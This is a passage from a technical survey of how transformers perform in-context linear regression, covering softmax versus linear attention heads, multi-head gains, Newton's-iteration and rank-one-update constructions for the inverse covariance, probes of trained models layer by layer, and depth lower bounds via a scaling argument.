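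exp(γ⟨x, x_q⟩ − ‖x‖²/2) = exp(γ²‖x_q‖²/2) · exp(−‖x − γx_q‖²/2).

The first factor on the right doesn't depend on x, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. This leaves the same Gaussian with its centre moved from 0 to γx_q. The weighted average of the labels is then γ⟨w*, x_q⟩, and an output weight of 1/γ gives the correct prediction. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the centre moves to γΣx_q instead, and the head needs a preconditioner, as a linear head does.

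Goel and colleagues can repeat the argument layer by layer because a linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian. But their data all follow one fixed linear model, so their network learns that model in training rather than in context.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* applies the limit to training in context. With noiseless labels, Gaussian inputs of any fixed invertible covariance and a suitable small initialisation, gradient flow on a softmax head brings the risk as close to zero as desired, provided the training prompts are long enough. The theorem doesn't give an explicit length. The paper also bounds the average squared distance between the head's output on N examples and its limit by a multiple of log(N)/Nᶜ, where c depends on the attention weights.

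Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* (Cui, Ren and colleagues, 2024) derives an error of order 1/N for one head only when γ² is below 1/2. Above that value, long queries concentrate attention on a few examples so often that the average in the paper's formula is infinite.

The limit does not help when the covariance changes from prompt to prompt. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (Barnfield, Sen and Sur, 2026) studies Gaussian tasks in which the covariance eigenvalues vary. In its model, a softmax head makes exactly the same prediction as a linear head in the infinite-prompt limit. The paper proves that no single softmax layer converges to the correct prediction, whatever its weights and however many heads it has.

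### What the second head gains in a finite prompt

The second head matters because real prompts are finite. Suppose head h has query-key weight γₕ and output weight μₕ, and the task weights have an average squared length of 1. For standard Gaussian inputs, He and colleagues approximate the loss of the layer by a formula that we can expand as

excess risk ≈ (1 − Σₕ μₕγₕ)² + ((1 + σ²)/N) Σₖ (dᵏ/k!) (Σₕ μₕγₕᵏ)²,

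where k runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sum Σₕ μₕγₕ is the step size η. The term k = 0 is the error from the average label, k = 1 is the sampling error of a gradient step, and the higher terms come from the curvature of the exponential. The guaranteed accuracy of this approximation improves only slowly with N, so the formula is better for comparing designs than for exact values.

With a single head, the sum over k equals μ²exp(dγ²). A small γ requires a large μ and amplifies the average label, while a large γ puts too much weight on a few examples. The best compromise is γ = 1/√d, which Chen and colleagues had found before, and the excess risk is then c/(1 + c) with

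c = e · d(1 + σ²)/N, where e ≈ 2.72.

With two opposite heads, all even terms vanish, and the terms from k = 3 upwards go to zero as γ does. This leaves the same formula without the factor e. Since every term is a square, no number of heads can achieve a lower error in this approximation. The remaining terms are the unavoidable error of a gradient step.

| Excess risk in the running example | N = 40 | N = 400 |
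|---|---|---|
| One softmax head (approximate formula) | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Two softmax heads, γ → 0 | 0.400 | 0.0612 |
| One linear head | 0.394 | 0.0610 |
| Least squares | 0.263 | 0.0132 |

He et al. describe the gain differently. They call the one-head predictor nonparametric and the two-head predictor parametric, and write that the extra head significantly improves the statistical rate. A parametric method estimates a fixed number of coefficients and usually has an error of order 1/N, while a nonparametric method such as a kernel smoother converges more slowly. However, they give no exponents, and for Gaussian inputs both predictors have errors of order d/N.

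Cui and colleagues confirm this for a fixed dimension and noiseless labels. Their single head has a loss of order 1/N. With the best output weight, their formula gives a loss about 3.2 times that of a gradient step in five dimensions and 2.85 times in twenty, and the ratio approaches e as the dimension grows. They also prove that two heads achieve a lower loss than one, using output weights of 2v and −v. These weights don't completely cancel the average label, and optimising their formula in high dimensions gives an error of about 1.25d/N, compared with 2.72d/N for one head and d/N for two opposite heads.

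The nonparametric description does fit inputs that aren't Gaussian. If each coordinate is uniform, for example, the one-head prediction is a curved function of the query even with unlimited data, unless γ is close to zero. The squared error from this curvature is of order γ⁴, while the average label contributes an error of order 1/(γ²N). Choosing γ to balance the two gives a total error of order N^(−2/3). With two heads, γ can be as small as necessary without amplifying the average label, so the error stays of order 1/N.

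He and colleagues also prove that the two-head predictor is close to Bayes-optimal "up to a proportional factor". When d and N grow with d/N approaching ξ, the ratio of its error to the Bayes error is at most

1 + 1 / [σ²(1 + ξσ²)(1 + σ² + 1/ξ)],

provided σ² + 1/ξ > 1. For the running example this is 2.1 with 40 examples and 1.19 with 400. But both errors include the noise in the query's own label, which hides much of the difference. In terms of excess risk, two heads are 2.3 times as far from optimal as the Bayes predictor with 40 examples, and 4.7 times with 400. The bound also grows without limit as the noise disappears, as we would expect from a method that takes only one gradient step.

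### What training finds

He and colleagues trained one-layer softmax models from random initial weights, with d = 5, 40 examples and noise variance 0.1. Each of the 500,000 training steps used 256 prompts. In every head, the part of KᵀQ that compares inputs became a multiple of the identity, and only the label contributed to the output. Each head can therefore be described by two numbers, γₕ and μₕ, which always had the same sign.

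The single head ended with μ ≈ 1.42 and γ ≈ 0.52, fairly close to the theoretical 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Two heads formed an opposite pair with γ ≈ 0.127 and μ ≈ 3.50. Their effective step size, 2γμ, was 0.887, compared with the best value of 0.879. With four heads, one was positive, two together acted as the negative one, and the fourth did almost nothing, so the layer made the same predictions as the two-head model. The plotted errors of all models with two or more heads lie on one curve, below that of the single head and close to that of a gradient step.

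In theory γ should approach 0, but in training it stopped at 0.127. By the approximate formula, the sampling error at this value is only about 0.1 per cent above its minimum, so a smaller γ would have reduced it very little. He et al. describe the loss near the optimum as a river valley whose floor slopes down very gently towards smaller γ. During training γ first rose and then fell, while the output weights kept growing.

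The exponential itself was unimportant. Two heads again formed an opposite pair, with effective step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01, when the exponential was replaced with 1 + tanh(x), or with 1 + Cx or (1 + Cx)² for several values of C, and the normalisation was kept. With correlated inputs, the pair learned a preconditioned step.

Training does not always produce an opposite pair. Chen and colleagues prove convergence for heads that all start with small positive weights, in a setting where each label has several components and each component depends on its own block of inputs. For each component, one head converges to the best single-head solution and the other heads' contributions fade away. With one component and two heads, training from such a start therefore leads to the one-head solution.

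Multiple heads help in their setting for a different reason. A single head that serves I equal components must divide its attention among all their inputs, while a specialised head compares only the inputs relevant to its own component. When prompts are long, using one head per component reduces the error by a factor of about I.

Cui and colleagues measured much larger gaps on noiseless tasks in five dimensions. They varied the number of heads and the embedding width, which the heads divide equally among themselves:

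| Prediction loss | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 0.190 | 0.0077 | 0.0172 | 0.0490 |
| Width 128 | 0.166 | 0.0058 | 0.0024 | 0.0061 |
| Width 256 | 0.161 | 0.0059 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |

Eight heads at width 64 had one twenty-fifth the loss of one head. In five dimensions, moving from a kernel smoother to one gradient step can explain only about a threefold reduction, so these models must be doing something more. Cui and colleagues adapted their experimental code from Garg and colleagues, and other parts of the model may contribute. The table also shows that dividing a fixed width among too many heads can raise the loss. At width 64, each of 16 heads has only four dimensions and cannot fully compare five-dimensional inputs. Heads this small don't always do worse, though, since 64 of them did best at width 256.

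Models with more heads did worse in one test. Cui and colleagues trained models on ordinary prompts and tested them on prompts whose examples were close to the query, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around it. The loss was 0.39 with one head and 1.23 with 16, while always predicting zero would give 1. In such a prompt the average label is almost the right answer, and an opposite pair of heads removes that average.

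### Prompts longer than those in training

He and colleagues trained their models on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. The softmax models' error kept falling as the prompt grew, but the error of linear attention, whose weights contained the fixed factor 1/40, began to rise beyond 40 examples.

But as in a linear layer, the step size stays at the value that suited the training length. Chen and colleagues bound the extra error by a term of order d²(1/N_train − 1/N_test)², which is small if the training prompts are long compared with the dimension. The two-head model in He and colleagues' experiment has a step size of about 0.88, so its excess risk would level off near 0.015 with unlimited examples. In the running example, after training on 40 examples, the best two-head model's excess risk levels off at 0.15, about the same as a linear layer's. For one head,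 the approximate formula gives a step size of 0.37 and a final excess risk of 0.40.

### How deeper models use their heads

In a model with several layers, not every layer needs many heads. In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) trained transformers of width 256 on sparse regression in which only 4 of 16 inputs affect the label. Models with more heads had lower excess risk, and with few examples the models beat least squares and ridge regression.

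To find out which heads mattered, they set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the error rose. No head stood out in the first layer, but in each later layer one head was much more important than the rest. They then pruned all but the most important head in each later layer and fine-tuned the model on the same kind of data. Using linear probes, they measured almost the same accuracy at every layer as in the original model. A model with a single head in every layer gave clearly different and worse results, which suggests that the benefit of extra heads comes from the first layer.

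Chen, Zhao and Zou propose that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run gradient descent on the result. The first layer multiplies each input feature by its estimated correlation with the label, which is the corresponding entry of g = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Features with no effect on the label have entries near zero, so the multiplication shrinks them.

Their construction uses linear attention with d heads in the first layer, one for each feature, and a width of 3d. In column k, head j computes

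(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼxₖⱼ = gⱼxₖⱼ,

which is the prediction of one gradient step that uses feature j alone. A single head over all features would add these d numbers together, whereas separate heads keep them apart as new features. Each later layer then needs only one head for a gradient step.

Gradient descent on the new features is equivalent to preconditioned gradient descent on the original ones, with gⱼ² as the preconditioner for feature j. Unlike the preconditioner of a single linear layer, this one depends on the prompt. For prompts with 40 examples, noise variance 0.25, standard Gaussian inputs and four active features with weights of ±1/2, gⱼ² averages 0.29 for an active feature and 0.03 for an inactive one. Steps along active features are therefore about nine times as long, so stopping early leaves the weights of the inactive features close to zero.

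For standard Gaussian inputs and s active features with weights of equal size, Chen, Zhao and Zou prove an excess risk of order

σ²(s/N + ds²/N²)

up to logarithmic factors. Least squares, ridge regression and ordinary gradient descent have an error of at least order σ²d/N when N is larger than d. The new bound matches the Lasso rate once N reaches about ds. It requires N to be at least of order t²s³d^(2/3), where t is the number of gradient steps, and for d = 16 and s = 4 this is already about 400t² without the constant. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the trained models' advantage on short prompts.

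To test the explanation more directly, Chen, Zhao and Zou took the first layer's output at several query positions, paired it with the true labels and ran gradient descent on these pairs. The error was lower when the first layer had four or eight heads than when it had one. A first layer with more heads evidently produces more useful features, but other ways of transforming the inputs could have the same effect, and the MLPs, which the theory leaves out, may also contribute.

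One head dominates in later layers, which is easy to explain for linear attention because one head is enough for a gradient step. A single softmax head would also pass on the average label, unless an earlier layer had already subtracted the mean from the labels. The additional heads in the first layer could also be used for this subtraction, but the masking and pruning experiments don't test for it.

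## Computing the inverse covariance: rank-one updates and Newton's iteration

Gradient descent reaches the ridge solution (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹g without computing the inverse, but the number of layers it needs grows in proportion to κ. A transformer can also compute the inverse explicitly, if the construction splits the inversion into steps that each fit in one layer.

### Adding one example at a time

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) list four operations that a single transformer layer can perform: copying entries from one column to a later one, multiplying matrices stored in the same column, dividing entries by another entry, and applying an affine map (a linear function plus a constant). They combine these operations to perform ridge regression, with a small update to the inverse for each example.

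Let M be the inverse of NλI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, so that the ridge solution is M Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Without any examples, M is I/(Nλ). A new example x adds the matrix xxᵀ, which has rank one, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse:

M ← M − (Mx)(Mx)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀMx).

The formula needs several multiplications but only one division, by a single number. For the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) with Nλ = 1, M goes from 1 to 1/2 after the first example and to 1/6 after the second. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is 10, so the ridge weight is 10/6 ≈ 1.67. The penalty makes it smaller than the true value of 2.

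Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform one such update, for one example, with a constant number of layers and a hidden width of order d². The width is this large because a column has to hold the whole matrix M, which has 400 entries when d = 20. The gradient-descent construction of Bai and colleagues uses only 43 rows for the same d. A complete regression also requires a new group of layers for every example, so 400 examples require at least 400 layers. However, the depth doesn't depend on κ, and the result is the ridge solution itself rather than an approximation that improves with more steps.

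### A closed form for one input variable

The division uses layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that the constructions so far omit. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a column's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation, so a construction can set the divisor by controlling the standard deviation.

With a single input variable, one such division is enough for the whole regression. The least-squares prediction with an intercept is

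ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C their covariance with the labels. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, computes this with two layers of linear attention, two heads and a hidden width of 4. The first layer subtracts the averages. In the second layer, the heads together produce the column

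(V, a, −a, −V),

where a is C(x − x̄) multiplied by a very small constant. The mean of this column is zero, and because a is so small, the standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2. Layer normalisation therefore turns a into a multiple of (C/V)(x − x̄). The skip connection adds the centred label, and an output weight restores the scale.

Because a has to be tiny, some weights are close to zero and others are huge. The construction scales the data by 1/(RN) for a large constant R and later undoes this with weights as large as R²N. With N = 50 and R = 50, these are 0.0004 and 125,000. This two-layer network is therefore not small by the parameter norm used here.

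The July 2026 version also needs many examples, because the query enters the averages as if it were an example with label zero. In November, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) removed this requirement by masking the query, without changing the size of the network.

Each paper also reports ten training runs for a network of this size, on prompts with 50 examples. The networks were trained to match the least-squares prediction rather than the true label, with a penalty on the weights to encourage simple solutions. If a trained network divides by V as the construction does, the divisor in its second layer normalisation should vary with V from prompt to prompt. The correlation between 1/divisor and 1/V exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs in each paper. The most accurate run in the July paper had a correlation of only 0.51. In the November paper,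 the most accurate run had a correlation of 0.97, but a run with a correlation of 0.35 was slightly more accurate than one with 0.99.

Training evidently finds the closed form sometimes, but other solutions also work well. One reason is that V is an average over 50 standard Gaussian inputs, so it usually lies within about 20 per cent of 1, where a short polynomial approximates 1/V well. Hagiwara also ran ordinary gradient descent on the slope. With the best step size, four steps gave an average squared error of 0.000061, close to the 0.000058 of the best trained network, so we can't tell from the error alone whether a network divides or iterates.

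### A Newton iteration in one layer

With d input variables, the inverse is a matrix, and one division is no longer enough. Newton's iteration avoids division altogether. To invert a matrix S, it starts from a rough guess M and repeats

M ← 2M − MSM.

The one-dimensional prompt from the previous sections, (1, 2) and (2, 4), has S = 2.5 and g = 5. Starting from M = 0.2, the iteration gives 0.3, 0.375, 0.3984 and 0.39999, approaching the correct inverse, 0.4. The corresponding predictions for x_q = 3 are 4.5, 5.625, 5.977 and 5.9999. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 reached 5.994 after ten layers.

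Fu and colleagues prove that one transformer layer can carry out one iteration with a hidden width of order d, even though the matrix has d² entries. No column stores the matrix. Instead, column i holds the pair (Txᵢ, xᵢ), where T is the current estimate of the inverse, so the matrix is present only through its effect on the inputs. If S is the sample covariance, two heads with ReLU attention update Txᵢ as follows:

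| Head | Query vector Qhᵢ | Key vector Khⱼ | Value Vhⱼ, added to the rows of Txᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −xᵢ/2 | Txⱼ | Txⱼ |
| 2 | xᵢ/2 | Txⱼ | −Txⱼ |

As in the gradient-descent construction, the two heads together undo the cut-off at zero, and their sum is −½⟨xᵢ, Txⱼ⟩Txⱼ. Averaged over the examples, this is −½TSTxᵢ. The column now holds Txᵢ − ½TSTxᵢ, and the MLP doubles it to (2T − TST)xᵢ, which is the next iterate applied to xᵢ. (The published proof sketch gives both heads the same value matrix, which would produce the absolute value of the score. The signs have to be opposite.)

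The whole network for k iterations has k + 8 layers. Three layers at the start compute the first estimate, T = αS: one copies the inputs, one multiplies them by αS and one removes a leftover term. Five layers at the end multiply each Txⱼ by its label, sum the results into a weight vector, and take its inner product with the query. All the weights in an iteration layer are of order one, so the parameter norm doesn't grow with κ. (Fu and colleagues leave out the division by N in S, which puts a factor of N into their weights instead.)

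Most of the eight extra layers only make the proof easier. One attention layer with two heads can make the prediction directly, with scores ⟨x_q, Txⱼ⟩ and values yⱼ. If the first estimate is αI instead of αS, the three initial layers are also unnecessary, because the prompt can supply αxᵢ from the start. This leaves k + 1 layers, provided the prompt puts each input and its label in one column and the heads mask the query.

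The construction performs least squares. It can also perform ridge regression if the prompt contains d artificial examples, one along each coordinate axis, with length √(Nλ) and label zero. They add λI to the sample covariance and leave g unchanged.

### Why the number of iterations is small

The matrix I − MS measures how far M is from the inverse. After one iteration it becomes

I − (2M − MSM)S = (I − MS)²,

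so each iteration squares the residual. The relative error of the weight vector is at most the largest eigenvalue of this residual in absolute value. If M starts as S divided by the square of its largest eigenvalue, the largest residual is 1 − 1/κ², in the direction where the inputs vary least. For κ = 10 it develops like this:

| Iterations | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
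| Largest residual | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.076 | 0.0058 | 0.00003 |

The first six iterations reduce the error only slightly, because squaring a number close to 1 barely changes it. After that, the error falls very quickly. Reaching a relative accuracy of 0.001 takes 10 iterations and therefore 18 layers, whereas the plain gradient-descent construction needed 126 layers for a similar accuracy.

In general, reaching a relative accuracy of δ takes about

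2 log₂ κ + log₂ ln(1/δ)

iterations. The first term counts the slow start and the second the fast finish. Extra accuracy costs very little: one more iteration takes δ from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶. Starting from a multiple of the identity halves the first term, because the largest initial residual is then 1 − 1/κ.

| Iterations for a relative accuracy of 0.001 | κ = 10 | κ = 100 | κ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
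| Starting from a multiple of S | 10 | 17 | 23 |
| Starting from a multiple of I | 7 | 10 | 13 |

Gatmiry and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, described in the next section, so the dependence on log κ is not specific to this method.

In the running example, with the bounds used earlier for gradient descent, ridge regression on 40 examples takes 19 layers (11 iterations) instead of about 160. With 400 examples, it takes 14 layers (6 iterations) instead of 30. The shorter version that starts from the identity needs 8 layers for 40 examples, so unlike the gradient-descent construction, it would fit into the 12-layer model that Garg and colleagues trained.

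If Newton's iteration starts with M = ηI, its residual after k iterations is (I − ηS) raised to the power 2ᵏ, which is also the residual of gradient descent with step size η after 2ᵏ steps. Each Newton iteration therefore doubles the number of gradient steps completed, while an ordinary gradient layer adds one, so seven Newton iterations give the same estimate as 128 gradient steps.

The iteration converges only if the starting scale α times the square of the largest eigenvalue is less than 2. Fu and colleagues print a formula for α that makes this product exactly 2, so the residual in the top direction starts at −1, becomes 1 and stays there. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, exclude this value. With α fixed in the weights, the construction is even more sensitive than gradient descent to a change in the scale of the inputs.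 If the starting residual in some direction is zero, tripling the inputs changes it to −80, and ten iterations raise that to the 1,024th power.

### Other ways to arrange the computation

Giannou and colleagues carry out the same iteration with linear attention and no MLP. They store the matrices explicitly in the first d columns of the prompt, along with a copy of the identity matrix. Linear attention multiplies three stored matrices in one layer, so one head can supply −MSM. The skip connection keeps the existing M, and a second head can supply another copy by multiplying M by the identity. Their construction takes two layers per iteration for a general matrix, but only one for a symmetric matrix such as a covariance.

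The complete regression takes k + 3 layers with two heads and a width of 4d + 3. For k = 10 and d = 20, that is 13 layers and a width of 83. The three extra layers form the covariance, apply its inverse to the query and incorporate the labels. For ridge regression, the only change is to invert S + λI instead of S. An earlier construction, in *Looped transformers as programmable computers* (2023), needed 13 layers for each iteration because it was built to use the transformer as a general computer.

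| | Method | Layers | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | rank-one updates, N examples | proportional to N | order d² |
| Hagiwara | closed form, one input variable | 2 | 4 |
| Fu and colleagues | k Newton iterations | k + 8 | order d |
| Giannou and colleagues | k Newton iterations | k + 3 | 4d + 3 |

The fast inverse also helps with losses that have no closed-form solution. In logistic regression the curvature of the loss changes with w, so Newton's method has to invert a new matrix at every step. Giannou and colleagues approximate one Newton step with 11 + 2k layers, where k is again the number of iterations for the inverse. The MLPs have to approximate several nonlinear functions, and the bound on their width grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error allowed in each step, which is a factor of 10,000 for ε = 0.1.

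Conjugate gradient is another classical alternative. It uses only gradients, but chooses each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress and computes each step size from the data. It needs on the order of √κ steps, and in exact arithmetic it finishes after at most d steps. *NLAFormer* (Ma, Gao and Ng, 2025) builds it from softmax-attention layers that perform basic matrix operations. For example, an inner product takes one layer with two heads, and a matrix-vector product takes two layers.

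One conjugate-gradient step consists of a matrix–vector product, two inner products, two divisions and three vector updates, most of which must run in sequence. With these building blocks, a step would take roughly half a dozen layers. For κ = 10 and an accuracy of 0.001, conjugate gradient needs about 12 steps, or around 70 layers in total, far more than Newton's iteration. However, conjugate gradient doesn't need a step size fixed in the weights, so in principle a change in the scale of the inputs does no harm. But Ma and colleagues prove their results only for matrices and vectors from a bounded set. They also rely on a general approximation theorem for the divisions, which doesn't determine how wide the MLPs have to be.

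### How a trained model progresses from layer to layer

Akyürek and colleagues had already found that the predictions of shallow trained transformers resemble those of gradient descent, while the predictions of deeper ones resemble those of ridge regression or least squares. They also used probes to recover the weight vector and the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ from the late layers. Gradient descent, rank-one updates and Newton's iteration all compute these two quantities, so finding them doesn't identify the algorithm.

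Fu and colleagues trained the same 12-layer model as Garg and colleagues, on the same kind of noiseless prompts. They froze the model and trained a new linear readout on each layer's output, which gave 12 sets of predictions. For each layer, they searched for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose errors were most similar to that layer's errors. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between the two lists of errors at all prompt lengths, which is 1 if the lists are proportional.

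The first two layers make no useful predictions. From layer 3 to layer 9, the number of Newton iterations that best matches each layer rises from 2 to 20, or about 3 per layer. The last layers match about 21 iterations with a similarity of 0.994, where both the transformer and Newton's method are close to least squares. The number of matching gradient steps grows exponentially, from 1 at layer 3 to many hundreds in the last layers. A model with 24 layers showed the same accelerating convergence.

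In a second experiment, half of the covariance eigenvalues were 100 and the other half 1, so κ was 100. The eigenvectors were random in every prompt, so the model could not rely on a fixed preconditioner. Its final predictions still matched those of 21 Newton iterations, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. Varying the step size or adding momentum would reduce the number of gradient descent steps to the order of √κ, but that is still dozens of steps, more than the model's 12 layers.

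These results are strong evidence against the idea that each layer takes one plain gradient step. The architecture also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads the prompt one item at a time, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer. Its errors were more similar to those of an algorithm that takes one gradient step per example (similarity 0.954) than to those of Newton's iteration (0.920).

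### Whether the algorithm is Newton's iteration

Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss, and not that it runs Newton's iteration specifically. They found a similar linear match with BFGS, a standard algorithm that builds up an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients. The evidence for a second-order method rests on convergence speed, because the similarities differ little between the candidate algorithms.

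This follows partly from how Newton's iteration and gradient descent are related. When started from a multiple of the identity, the two follow the same path at different speeds. A model that moves along this path at an accelerating pace will match Newton's iteration linearly and gradient descent exponentially, whatever its layers compute. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S, which makes the paths slightly different, and Newton's iteration does match better in the early layers. At layer 3, the similarity is 0.929 for Newton's iteration and 0.870 for gradient descent. But the main table tests gradient descent only after 1, 50, 100 and further multiples of 50 steps, which puts it at a disadvantage in the early layers. In the last layer, the similarities are 0.994 for Newton's iteration and 0.987 for gradient descent.

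Conjugate gradient matches the trained model about as well as Newton's iteration does:

| Layer | Newton iterations | Similarity | Conjugate-gradient steps | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.937 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 4 | 0.930 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | 12 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 37 | 0.994 |

Fu and colleagues rule out conjugate gradient because the number of steps it needs to match the model roughly triples every two layers, which means it converges more slowly than the model. But this baseline seems wrong. In 20 dimensions, conjugate gradient should finish within 20 steps, yet the reported similarities keep changing up to step 40. Rounding errors may be the cause, since the covariance is nearly singular when the number of examples is close to 20. BFGS with exact step sizes and the usual starting point also produces the same estimates as conjugate gradient on a least-squares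 loss. If the number of steps needed to match the model grows linearly with depth for only one of the two methods, the difference must come from the step sizes or the arithmetic.

A modified form of gradient descent can be just as fast. *Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners* (Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024), which Fu and colleagues cite in a footnote, describes a variant that updates the inputs as well as the labels. It approximates the inverse implicitly and converges at a second-order rate. If each layer replaces x with (I − γS)x, a direction with variance s has variance s(1 − γs)² in the next layer. With γ equal to a third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, one layer reduces κ from 100 to about 45. Each further layer, with γ adjusted, divides a large κ by about 2.25, so the depth grows with log κ. Fu and colleagues regard this as support for their claim,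 and it does support the claim about speed. But it also means that a network can reach this speed with layers that look like gradient descent, as long as the attention is not input-preserving.

The hidden width gives some evidence about which layout a trained model uses. Fu and colleagues trained models with 12 layers and one head at several widths. Widths of 32 and 64 were enough to imitate least squares in 20 dimensions, while smaller ones failed. They consider this consistent with their theorem, which requires a width of order d. But their construction stores both Txᵢ and xᵢ, which needs 40 rows, not counting the label, and that is more than a width of 32 can hold. The modified gradient descent needs only the 21 rows of the standard prompt.

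The rate of 3 iterations per layer also doesn't fit the construction, which completes one per layer. Giannou and colleagues explain that every estimate in these algorithms is a polynomial in S and that one layer of linear attention can at most triple its degree. Two layers can therefore reach at most degree 9, while two Newton iterations reach degree 7 and two iterations of a third-order variant, which cubes the residual instead of squaring it, reach degree 17. Their trained linear-attention models, with d = 10, 50 examples and up to six layers, made predictions between those of the two methods, consistent with this limit. Softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalisation are not polynomials, so the limit doesn't apply to the model of Fu and colleagues, but its layers must compute something other than the constructed iteration.

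A trained model may be faster than Newton's iteration because training can adapt it to the eigenvalues of its data. With 40 standard Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, κ is about 34. Newton's iteration from a multiple of S takes 13 iterations to reach a relative accuracy of 0.001, and its estimate is then a polynomial of degree 16,383. The best polynomial for that range of eigenvalues reaches the same accuracy with degree 21. Newton's iteration uses a much higher degree because it works for any eigenvalues below its limit. A model trained on one distribution doesn't need this generality, and "3 iterations per layer" may mostly measure how much computation it saves by specializing.

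Tests outside the training distribution can distinguish a general algorithm from a specialised one. For fixed examples, the prediction from Newton's iteration is a linear function of the query. Giannou and colleagues varied one coordinate of the query and plotted their models' outputs. Within the range that covers at least 99 per cent of the training inputs, the outputs followed Newton's iteration. Outside it, the outputs of the models without layer normalisation no longer formed a straight line. Layer normalisation made the models more accurate within the training range but caused spikes outside it. A model with 5 layers did better outside the range than models with 7, 10 or 12.

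As the first section described, Garg and colleagues' model became inaccurate when its inputs were tripled, and Hill and colleagues' models failed outside their training subspace. Newton's iteration with a fixed α would also fail on tripled inputs. The subspace failure is better evidence that the models don't run Newton's iteration, because the iteration treats all directions alike as long as the eigenvalues stay in range.

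The theorem also assumes a different architecture from that of the trained models. It uses ReLU attention in which every column can attend to all examples, while the trained models use causal softmax attention. Each column of a causal model has its own estimate T, so the sum in the attention layer would mix different estimates and no longer give a Newton iteration.

Trained models differ most clearly from Newton's iteration in their precision. Newton's iteration squares the residual at each step, so once the residual is small, the error becomes negligible within a layer or two. The transformers of Liu and colleagues levelled off at a squared error of 10⁻⁸, where the residual is about 10⁻⁴, and one more iteration should bring the squared error to about 10⁻¹⁶. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, the later layers also converge more slowly than Newton's iteration. They explain that the error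 is already so small that there is little to gain in training from reducing it further. Giannou and colleagues similarly found that linear-attention models without layer normalisation stopped improving after four layers, which they attribute to the training method. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that trained models resemble Newton's iteration only in the middle layers and on data like those in training.

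## The minimum number of layers when the input covariance varies

Plain gradient descent needs a number of layers proportional to κ. Accelerated gradient descent reduces this to √κ, and Newton's iteration to log κ. Gatmiry and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the last two rates. In their tasks the labels have no noise, the examples determine w*, and the eigenvalues of the sample covariance can lie anywhere between α and β. Here κ = β/α is set by the range across all prompts, so it can be large even if the eigenvalues within each prompt are equal. To keep the error small on every prompt, input-preserving attention needs on the order of √κ layers and unrestricted attention needs on the order of log κ, whatever the weights.

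### The scaling argument

Suppose we multiply all the inputs and labels in a prompt by γ and leave the query unchanged. The examples still fit w*, so the correct prediction ⟨w*, x_q⟩ stays the same, but the sample covariance is multiplied by γ². A correct transformer must therefore give the same output for every γ, and the proof shows that a shallow transformer cannot do this.

A single linear attention layer predicts (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩, which is proportional to γ². If the sample covariance is s times the identity, the prediction is ηs times the correct value. To keep the prediction within 25 per cent of the correct value, ηs must lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so κ can be at most 1.7.

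More layers bend the line into a curve. In input-preserving attention, the score between two examples is always proportional to γ², so each layer raises the highest power of γ in the label row by two. After L layers the prediction is a polynomial in γ with only even powers, which makes it a polynomial of degree at most L in s. ReLU attention has the same property because max(γ²a, 0) = γ² max(a, 0). The polynomial is zero at s = 0, since examples made of zeros add nothing to the query's label slot. (The published proof counts powers of γ and doesn't use the fact that they are all even. Without it, the argument would give only κ^(1/4).)

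Let p(s) be the prediction divided by the correct value. Then 1 − p(s) equals 1 at s = 0 and has to be small everywhere between α and β. Among polynomials of degree L with this starting value, a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial T_L has the smallest maximum on the interval. The worst relative error is therefore at least

1/T_L((κ + 1)/(κ − 1)) ≈ 1/cosh(2L/√κ),

where the approximation holds for large κ. With √κ/2 layers this is 65 per cent, with √κ layers 27 per cent, and with 2√κ layers 4 per cent. Gatmiry and colleagues use a coarser version, in which the error is at least a quarter whenever the degree is at most √κ/6.

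Unrestricted attention can update the inputs as well as the labels, so queries, keys and values can all contain high powers of γ. Linear attention multiplies the three together, so the highest power in the example columns can triple in every layer. After L layers, the prediction can reach degree (3^L − 1)/2 in s, which is 1, 4, 13 and 40 for one to four layers. The required degree is still of order √κ, but the number of layers needed to reach it is only of order log κ.

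Gatmiry and colleagues also state the log κ bound for ReLU attention, but their proof has a gap in that case. After the first unrestricted layer, a score is a sum of different powers of γ, and its sign can change with γ. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, so the result can be a piecewise polynomial in γ, and the degree argument doesn't directly apply to it. Their proof therefore establishes the log κ bound only for linear attention, while the √κ bound holds for both types.

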